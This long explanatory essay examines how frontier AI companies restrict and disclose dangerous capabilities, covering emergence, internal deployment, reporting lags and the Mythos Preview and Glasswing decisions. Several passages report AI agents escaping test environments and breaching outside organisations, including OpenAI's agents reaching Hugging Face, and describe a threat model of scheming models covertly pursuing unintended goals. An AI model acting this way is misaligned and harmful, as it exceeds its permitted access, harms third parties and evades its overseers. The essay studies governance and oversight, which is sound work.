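# Dangerous AI capabilities known only to a few companies: restriction, disclosure and who decides

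## The question and its terms

A few companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier models. Before a company releases a new one to the public, its staff test what it can do. Sometimes they find a dangerous capability, and for a while nobody outside the company knows about it. Developers, governments and researchers disagree about whether the company should hold the model back, whom it should tell, and whether it should make these decisions itself.

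In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic described such a case in a joint statement. While testing unreleased models (trained but not offered to the public), researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They later told the public that the weaknesses exist, lie in the underlying mathematics and pose no immediate threat. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outside readers have to trust them that there is no immediate threat.

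A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to severe harm, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software or helping someone make a biological weapon. When a company finds one, people have to settle both what should happen to it and who decides. These questions are easy to confuse, but someone can think that OpenAI and Anthropic handled the cryptographic weaknesses exactly right and still object that two private companies made most of the decisions. It is also possible to accept that developers should decide while thinking that these two told the public too little.

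### Restriction and disclosure

Restricted access means that a developer supplies a model, or some of its functions, only to approved users. Disclosure means telling someone outside the company about a capability. A company can do either without the other, so they are not opposite ends of a scale from secrecy to openness.

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at hacking, from general sale but published its system card (the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards). In the 244-page card, Anthropic gave the large increase in capabilities as its reason for withholding the model. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic had never before published a system card for a model it was not selling.

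In December 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek did the reverse and released V3.2 as an open-weight model, which anyone can run or modify after downloading its parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). DeepSeek's system card did not mention any safety tests before release. In Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, Shakeel Hashim acknowledged that the company might have run such tests and kept the results to itself, and he thought V3.2 was probably too weak to be dangerous. He objected that nobody outside the company could know, and that a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model once it is released.

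Restriction also comes in degrees. Anthropic released a later model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. It supplied a small number of trusted partners with the same model, named Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted.

A model that customers cannot buy may still be in internal deployment, which means that the company that made it uses it for real work. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies that develop them, and think some may never be released. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an outside author's summary of the model's system card, an early version of Mythos Preview went into internal use on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the card appeared.

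### Who hears, and how much

Saying that a company "disclosed" a capability means little without specifying who was told and how much. The company may tell the public, a government, the affected parties or evaluators. Affected parties are the people whose systems or safety the capability threatens, such as the engineers who maintain software in which a model has found a flaw. Evaluators are outside specialists who test models. These groups overlap. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute is both a government body and an evaluator.

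Companies can also disclose different amounts. A company can reveal only that a capability exists, or it can also report how strong the capability is, with scores and success rates. It can explain how its staff obtained the result, which in the cryptographic case would mean the mathematics of the attack. Or it can hand over the model itself, which lets the recipient find out much of the rest directly.

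The public learned that the cryptographic weaknesses exist but very little about their strength. The US government learned more, though the companies have not said in what detail. The public got extensive test results for Mythos Preview, but the model itself went to the partners in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic lets a few major technology companies use it to find and patch flaws. The AI Security Institute also got early access. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the institute's job was to find out whether the model was a meaningful step change and exactly where the risk lay.

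Different readers may see different versions of even a single document. In a separate report on the risk that Mythos Preview might misuse its access to an organisation's systems, Anthropic redacted some passages for the public but let its technical staff read them. It also promised to show the passages to some external reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. Stix and colleagues recommend this kind of selective disclosure, which they call targeted transparency, as a standing practice. Companies would give cleared staff and relevant government agencies the details of a system's capabilities, tests and safeguards before using it internally.

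A government or another outside body can be told about a capability without having a say over it. In a pre-release review, such a body examines a model before the public can use it. The review may end in advice that the developer can ignore or in a binding decision.

### Emergence

Developers train a model, largely by having it predict text, instead of programming each ability, and then find out what it has learned. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text overall, falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power, data and parameters in the right proportions. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws.

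A model's specific abilities need not follow the trend in its overall performance. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of three-digit addition in OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got the sums right less than 1% of the time, a model with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80% right. The paper compares this to weather forecasting, where a season's average is easier to predict than the weather on a given day.

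They gave a second reason for surprise, which applies more strongly as models grow. People can type anything into a model, so an ability may go unnoticed until someone happens to try the input that brings it out. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic. A company that tests a model before release will mostly find the capabilities it thought to test for.

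Under the usual definition, from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it simply by extrapolating from the smaller ones. That paper lists 137 such abilities, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025). For example, GPT-3 scored no better than chance on a test of how words change their meaning with context, and its developers suspected the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM then beat chance without any major design change, after training with about eight times as much computing power. Because models also improve through better training, a slightly broader definition is more useful for policy: an emergent capability is one that smaller or earlier models lack and that nobody clearly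 predicted before testing the model.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that much of the suddenness comes from the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose that a task has L steps, that each step succeeds with probability p, and that the steps are independent of one another. The whole task then succeeds with probability $p^L$. (Their steps are tokens, the digits or fragments of words that a model writes one after another, but the same sum works for the stages of a longer job.) For a task of 20 steps it comes out like this:

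| Chance that each step succeeds | Average number of failed steps | Chance that the whole task succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

A researcher who counts failed steps sees steady progress down the table, while one who counts only finished tasks sees almost nothing and then a leap. A small test can also miss the ability entirely. At a success rate of 0.80 per step, the model finishes the task about once in 87 attempts, so a test with 100 questions would show no successes nearly a third of the time, and the researcher might report that the model lacks the ability.

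The evidence for this account was strong but limited. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same GPT-3 arithmetic answers by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly instead of jumping. When they added more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. They acknowledged that the steps in a real task are not independent. Wei and colleagues had already noted that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual gains, though they thought this was at best an incomplete explanation.

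Even if Schaeffer and colleagues are entirely right that the underlying skill grows slowly, the danger can arrive quickly, because the harm often depends on complete success, shown in the last column of the table. An intruder who gets through 18 of the 20 stages of an attack on a power company has not cut off the power. The slow growth does offer a warning sign, provided that somebody measures the separate steps instead of waiting for the first complete success.

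The evidence doesn't fully support either position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) provides some of the evidence for the remaining jumps. It tracked models during training on two multiple-choice benchmarks and scored them with continuous measures, including the probability they gave to the right answer. Even on these measures, performance improved only once the loss had fallen below a certain point. Berti and colleagues also doubt that counting wrong tokens is a sensible way to mark arithmetic, because a model that answers 2724 when the sum is 9724 has only one digit wrong but is out by 7,000. Yet they also report that Sun and Wang compared thousands of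 models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them.

Chance may explain part of the disagreement. In work described in the same survey, Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small models at each size from different random starting points. Near the critical size, the runs fell into two clusters, successes and failures. Any one run could look like a leap, even though the share of runs that succeeded rose smoothly with size. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that abilities also arrive abruptly during training, at varying moments, though earlier and more often in larger models. A company that trains one enormous model once could therefore predict only the probability that it will gain an ability, even if the company knew exactly how that probability changes with size.

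Researchers who know what to look for inside a model can do better than give odds that an ability will appear. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small language models with identical settings and watched for an internal component that precedes induction, roughly the ability to continue a pattern that has occurred before. How early the component formed predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models gained the ability, and the warning typically came about 15% of the training run in advance. In another experiment, the same component gave a false alarm in all ten runs that could not acquire the ability, and Howe had to add a further condition to eliminate these errors. The result covers small models and abilities with a known precursor, so it is far from covering hacking.

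### Was Mythos a surprise?

In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) called Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits (working attacks on software flaws) a "step-change" over earlier frontier models. They gave it as one of the main reasons for the model's restricted release. Anthropic also said that it had not trained the model specifically to write exploits and that the skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which sounds like emergence.

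Dean Ball, who had helped to draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, disagreed in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He wrote that close observers should not find Mythos especially surprising, since it was "right about on trend" for its size and the computing power behind it. He added that people had forecast expert-level hacking by AI for years, and that the Action Plan gave the issue a prominent place for that reason.

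Events in the months before the announcement largely support his view. In December 2025 OpenAI warned that its next models might reach very high levels of cyber capability. ABP Live's *OpenAI Says Its Next AI Models Could Create ‘High’ Cyber Threats* gives the scores behind the warning. On capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles with a hidden target, OpenAI's models had gone from 27% in August to 76% in November. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, notes another jump in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, the model before Mythos. The security firm Aisle later reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models, which led the Cloud Security Alliance to ask whether Mythos was a discontinuity or an acceleration of an existing trend.

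Ball's exact claim is harder to assess, because judging whether a model is on trend for its computing power requires knowing that computing power. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public record and found no figure for training compute for 19 of 27 closed systems, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. A trend in general capability would not settle the matter either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale and finds the frontier rising by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A combined measure like this can rise steadily even while one skill improves sharply.

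The best outside measurement partly supports each side. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), the AI Security Institute called the model a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. It found continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Gradual gains in separate skills and a sudden rise in completed long chains are about what one would expect from the 20-step table. Cheng and colleagues likewise worried most that the model could join its partial results into complete attacks. Nobody has shown whether the arithmetic explains the leap.

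Sven Herpig, a cybersecurity expert at the think tank interface, told a German newspaper that it had been clear a language model would eventually acquire such capabilities, but that he was surprised by how quickly it happened. His remarks appear in interface's *Claude Mythos' impact on Cybersecurity*.

### What a threshold requires

That difference matters because much of the planning for dangerous models relies on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which stronger safeguards or restrictions apply. To set one, somebody has to name the ability, devise a test for it and choose the score that counts as too high. Companies could do this for hacking because they foresaw it, but nobody can do it for an ability no one has thought of. If the tests also lack the input that would reveal such an ability, the developer may release the model without knowing the ability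 is there.

People who expect AI models to gain an ability but don't know when must test often enough to catch it, which is expensive if the test involves human volunteers. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that a large study of whether a model helps people do harm can take months, while new models appear far more often. It proposes estimating how much harmful help a new model would give from its scores on ordinary benchmarks, using a weighted sum with weights from experiments on older models. Researchers would then run a human trial only as an occasional check or when the estimate passes a preset threshold. This would reduce the number of trials, but it assumes that the old relation between benchmark scores and harm still holds. If the harmful skill increases sharply while benchmark scores rise as before, the estimate will be too low when a trial is most needed.

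A threshold can also leave the decision open. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview on its own judgement. It had a policy with thresholds of this sort when it tested the model, but it said the policy did not require it to withhold the model.

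## Why capabilities inside a few firms escape scrutiny

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview on its own judgement, few people outside the company knew enough about the model to question the decision. Some researchers expect this to become the normal situation, and they have built an argument for outside oversight on it:

1. Companies use their strongest models internally before they release them, if they release them at all.
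2. Most legal duties take effect when a model reaches the public.
3. Outsiders cannot test a model they cannot reach.
4. A company gains both from keeping such a model secret and from using it to work faster.
5. So the public learns about dangerous capabilities late, or learns only what the company chooses to tell.

Even a company with honest and careful staff would know far more than anyone who might want to check its decisions.

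### Internal use before release

In April 2025 Stix and colleagues, most of them at Apollo Research, gathered public evidence about AI companies' internal deployment of their models. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. The company finished Voice Engine, which imitates a speaker's voice, in late 2022 and kept it internal for over a year. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that in May 2022 Anthropic had a model as capable as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November. The researchers described this evidence as limited, because companies publish little about internal deployment.

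Better evidence came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and Anthropic let METR's staff examine internal data for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that METR found at Anthropic, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Model 2 was the first, and it had been finished for at least three months when METR published its report on 5 November.

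In *If it's not safe for the public*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Brinton used a chart from METR's report to estimate how far Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones. The average lead from late February to late September 2026 was about five points on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. In September, Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, estimated that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. If the two scales match, five points is about four months of progress. Some of that gap comes from careful testing before release, so a gap alone doesn't show that a company is hiding anything.

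The gap matters because companies use these models differently from the way customers use public ones. Kwon and Casper (2026) write in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that public models are trained to refuse harmful requests and have content filters and limits on use, but that companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally. These versions comply with any request, and companies use them because researchers get more out of them.

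An internal model may also have privileges that no customer's copy gets, such as reading the company's private code, writing experimental code and starting training runs. Employees with the right permissions can change its instructions or connect it to other AI systems, so one careless or malicious person could redirect it towards something harmful. A company might also use the model for higher-stakes work, such as analysing detailed records of how its users behave, or designing and running the experiments that lead to the next model. Kwon and Casper conclude that internal deployment is "upstream" of public deployment, because decisions that no outsider can examine determine which models the public gets and when.

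A company controls its own environment and knows its employees in a way it cannot know anonymous customers. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that a stranger will misuse the model, but a weaker one to the two dangers that Stix and colleagues concentrate on. In the first, a company unknowingly gives its research work to a scheming model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the second, a company uses its internal models to accumulate so much power that it disrupts democratic institutions, and nobody outside notices in time.

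Stix and colleagues also suspect that the company may know less about its model's abilities than one would expect. Staff may start using a model before anyone has systematically tested it, and then discover its abilities, including harmful ones, as they use it. They call this part of their account speculative.

### Law and access

Some legal duties may apply before an AI system is released. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. They found that in most of them, a court or regulator could read the word "deploy" more broadly than public or commercial release, and that some definitions explicitly include internal use. But where the broader reading is only possible, it remains uncertain until a court or regulator adopts it.

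Kwon and Casper examined four frameworks from 2025 and found gaps in all of them. The laws in California and New York mention internal use but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined, and a proposed federal bill would allow enforcement only once a company releases a system externally. Most of these rules also assume that a model changes at distinct moments, such as a launch or an annual review, but a company can adjust an internal model continuously and connect it to new tools without producing a new version.

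Even a perfectly worded law would leave the regulator short of information. When a company sells a model, users complain, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. A model used only internally produces none of these signals, so a regulator may not know it exists. The federal bill would let officials demand code and data, but they would have to know which company to ask. Kwon and Casper call the problem circular, because "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel". They contrast AI with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it comes in.

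Voluntary risk assessments are also timed to model releases. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the current standard is to assess a single model's risks when it is released to the public. METR prefers to assess a whole company periodically, and piloted this in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which took part voluntarily. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is based on that pilot.

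Independent researchers without such an invitation can do very little. In Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), Kevin Frazier, a specialist in AI law at the University of Texas, warns that only people with access to tokens (the units of text that AI models process) and to the chips that run the models can do the research needed to hold the companies accountable. His point applies even to models on public sale. Money and chips would not help with an unreleased model, because only the company has a copy. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* therefore describes the dangers of internal models as invisible to the public, policymakers and outside auditors.

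The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute outside the AI safety field, takes a similar position. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

### Secrecy and speed

Stix and colleagues explain why a company might keep its best model to itself even if it could sell it. AI researchers are the scarcest and most expensive workers an AI company has. A model that does part of their job helps the company build the next model sooner, and that model speeds up the research further. Selling the model would give rivals the same help. A company that expects the leader to take most of the market therefore has reason to stop selling its best models and to say less about them.

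In 2025 this was mostly a prediction, but METR's work at Anthropic now supports the part about speed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main estimate, that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this number is very uncertain. It also warned that benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may overstate the real improvement.

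The claim about secrecy also has support, though Anthropic gave a safety reason for it as well as a commercial one. Under its agreement with METR, the company could redact any non-public information. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a longer defence by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might also show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

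Both of his reasons can be true at once, but an outside reader can't tell from the redactions or the explanation whether they are, because a company acting only from commercial motives could make the same redactions and give the same explanation.

### Two versions of one report

An example from August 2026 shows how much can depend on which version of a risk report a person reads. In its public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up the company's research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR saw, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just below two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators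 implied a factor of 1.97.

The public sentence fairly summarized the central estimate but left out the doubt, which was important for a decision about safeguards. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a capability level meant to give notice before the danger becomes serious. The public learned this in November, nearly four months later.

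### How late outsiders heard in 2026

Several events from 2026, mostly incidents in which AI systems got into someone else's computers, give a rougher measure of delay. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Google confirmed in September, after a press report, that something similar had happened in one of its tests in May. In June an AI system gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September.

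Broadband Breakfast also describes the July incident in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) left a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The incident's dates come from OpenAI's August technical report and from press coverage.

The last row of the table concerns a mathematical capability. In September OpenAI claimed that a model it had not released had produced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 6 October it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the same model.

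| Event | Happened | Company knew | A government heard | Public heard | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to Australian Medicare portal | June | – | 10 September | – | 72 to 101 days until the government heard |
| Anthropic's test breaches | from April | – | – | 30 July | 91 to 120 days from the earliest breach |
| Google's test breach | May | – | – | September | 93 to 152 days |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | – | 16 July, from Hugging Face | 3 to 5 days |
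| OpenAI's mathematics model | – | – | – | September | unknown |

A dash marks a date that is not established. Where only the month is known, the lag is a range.

In three of the five cases, outsiders waited between ten weeks and five months. But the column showing when the company knew is almost empty, and without those dates nobody can tell whether a company was slow to notice or slow to disclose. In the Hugging Face case, the delay came from failing to notice. OpenAI established that its agents were probably responsible a week after the attack, by which time Hugging Face had already told the public about the break-in. Having a victim with its own security staff and reasons to speak also helped bring the incident to light.

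All but the last row measure delay in reporting what AI systems did, which is only partial evidence about delay in reporting what they can do. A break-in shows that a system is able to break in, so a late report of the incident is also a late report of that ability. In other cases, capabilities might come out sooner than incidents, because companies have reason to delay embarrassing news about an accident and to boast about an impressive result, as OpenAI did with its mathematics. They could also come out later, because a dangerous ability that a company finds in a test has no victim who might report it. The table also leaves out anything that companies have still not disclosed, so it understates the typical delay.

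The mathematics model is the only direct evidence about a capability here. Measuring the lag would require knowing when OpenAI's staff first realised what the model could do, and only the company could provide that date.

### Replies to the argument

Companies already publish a great deal voluntarily, such as the long system card for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's published numbers have sometimes held up well. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, put the acceleration of its progress at 1.7 times. METR's own figure was 1.9. According to Infobae, METR said its figure was higher because it had included newer, unreleased models. The published figure is well within METR's interval, so readers of the card were not badly misled.

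The public learns something from voluntary reports, but they may not be enough, because the company chooses what to include and when to publish. Reports can also contain mistakes that readers have little chance of catching. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as negative. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which took into account the changes Anthropic was expected to make, contained no remaining complaint about how the company presented the evidence.

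METR maintained a more serious objection in both reviews, that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. By November, METR was describing roughly this situation at Anthropic, with people still in charge and AI working mostly as an assistant. Outside review of a voluntary report had identified the weak point months earlier. Reviewers can't make such corrections when a company publishes nothing, as was the case with DeepSeek's safety tests for V3.2.

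Another reply is that trade secrecy is lawful and no company owes its competitors an account of its research. This correctly answers the accusation that companies are breaking a rule, but most critics want to change the rules, and their proposals rarely require publishing everything. There are precedents for limited disclosure in other dangerous industries. Stix and colleagues looked at how governments regulate biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, among others, and found that these regimes often involve sharing safety-critical information with selected recipients. Kwon and Casper note that drug companies must submit detailed trial plans and results to the US regulator before and during testing.

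A company can keep technical details from rivals and still share them with a government. McCandlish's worry about giving others a roadmap is a strong reason to leave those details out of a public report, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from a regulator bound to confidentiality. Each additional reader does still increase the risk of a leak.

Brinton goes further on the same facts and would forbid companies to use unreleased models for research and development. The ban would close the gap between what companies use and what the public can see. It would also give a company a new motive to release a dangerous model early, because its researchers could not use the model until then.

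Finally, early results are often wrong, and a company that announced each one would raise false alarms. METR reports that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to interpret much of the evidence, and METR's view of what might slow future progress changed several times during the 11 weeks. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. If Anthropic had announced that figure in October, the public would have been worse informed.

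How much delay this justifies depends on how long checking takes. A few weeks to repeat a test seems reasonable, and a company could tell a government about a provisional result in the meantime. It can sometimes tell the public too, as OpenAI did when it published its 722 manuscripts with a warning that those without computer-checked proofs might contain errors. The case for delay is weakest for incidents like those in the table. Once a company has confirmed that its system entered someone else's computers, the owner needs to know, even if nobody can yet explain how the system did it.

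## Leaving the decision to the developer

A company knows far more about its unreleased models than any outsider, which is one argument for letting it decide. By the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, its staff had used early versions for six weeks and had seen how the model behaved on real work and where it fell short of a human engineer. A government that received the model that day would have had to learn all this before deciding.

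Developers can also act within days, and few regulators work that fast. On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI's staff concluded that they could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model the company had not yet released. OpenAI disclosed this publicly the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

A developer can also give defenders access before attackers, which matters a lot because skill at finding software flaws helps both the people who repair a program and the people who attack it. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can cut off a customer who abuses it, which is impossible once people have downloaded the model. Anthropic showed that a developer can withdraw access in June 2026, when it suspended two models for all its customers to comply with a US export-control order.

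### From GPT-2 to structured access

OpenAI tried a simpler form of restriction in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. It withheld the full version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news, spam or impersonations. It published a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, after watching for misuse at each stage. By then, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean that the caution worked or that the risk was small. Two graduate students had already published their own copy of the full model in August.

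In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the worry about GPT-2 was reasonable at the time, though the model turned out to be harmless. With Mythos Preview, by contrast, Anthropic faced a specific danger, because the model could already produce working attacks on software that almost everyone uses.

Staged release only delays publication, and afterwards the developer has no control over the model. In *Structured Access* (2022), the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane described an alternative in which the developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets people use it through an interface that the developer controls. Users cannot copy the model, take it apart or remove its safeguards. OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3 in roughly this way since 2020.

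Structured access lets a developer decide who may use which of a model's functions, and change that decision later. It also leaves that power with the developer for as long as the model is in use, whereas OpenAI gave up its power over GPT-2 after nine months.

### How a threshold leads to a release decision

Companies then built capability thresholds into written policies. Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December. Under both, the company tests each new model against its thresholds, adds safeguards if the model crosses one, and decides whether the remaining risk is low enough.

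OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model reaches High if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and Critical if it could open new ones. In cybersecurity, one way to reach Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI will not release a High model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it plans no release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

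In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach. By August the company was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic's policy now ties safeguards less closely to capability thresholds. Earlier versions required the company to decide which "AI Safety Level", a package of required safeguards, each model needed. Since version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic still has to say whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it gives more weight to an overall judgement of risk. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more accountable. But Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development when its safeguards were inadequate, and would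 no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy has changed several times since, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

Anthropic's decision about biology in its June model, Mythos 5, is an example of how the policy works. The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it significantly helps people with basic technical training make a known kind of weapon. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to make a new kind.

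In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as past the lower threshold and said it was much less clear than before whether the model had passed the higher one. Its strongest evidence came from a harmless exercise in which six biologists, each working with an expert user of language models, had 16 hours to design a defence for rice against an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the three biologists without specialist knowledge of plant disease produced better plans than all three specialists. Anthropic still concluded that the model fell short of the higher threshold, because it was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors.

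Anthropic restricted the model's biology skills without waiting for it to reach the formal threshold, because staff thought it might already be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas. This is a good argument for discretion, since a rule that applied only above the threshold would not have restricted those skills.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The decision about Mythos Preview did not come from the policy. Early in training, Anthropic's staff saw signs that the model would be very capable. For the first time, they spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before letting employees use it widely, in case it damaged the company's systems. In later tests, it found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers.

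On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos Preview generally. The model's *System Card* (2026) assessed four risks under the policy: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, models that act against their developers' wishes, and automated research. Anthropic judged catastrophic risk to be low overall. Hacking was not one of the four risks and was covered in a separate chapter.

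The policy would have allowed Anthropic to release the model, so a critic can say it failed its first big test. A defender can answer that the policy covers catastrophes, which was indeed its purpose, and that the company was free to be stricter about lesser harms. But if a company's most important decision to withhold a model was voluntary, its written policy gives the public little assurance about the next such decision.

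According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company instead gave its Mythos Preview model to 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

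The announcement described two flaws that the model had found and the software's makers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. The other, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint that keeps the details secret now but lets the company prove later that it knew them.

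Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations on 2 June to the original 50 or so. The new organisations were based in more than 15 countries, and many worked in fields that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

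By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. These flaws remain dangerous until somebody repairs them, and Anthropic acknowledged that the slow part was now checking the reports, passing them on and installing the fixes. It also expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so the head start was short.

Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote on his weblog that the risks were credible and that extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off, even though he had no access himself.

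### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released a version, Fable 5, to the public on 9 June. Less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out. The safeguards that set Fable 5 apart from Mythos 5 are classifiers, separate AI systems that check the conversation for dangerous requests.

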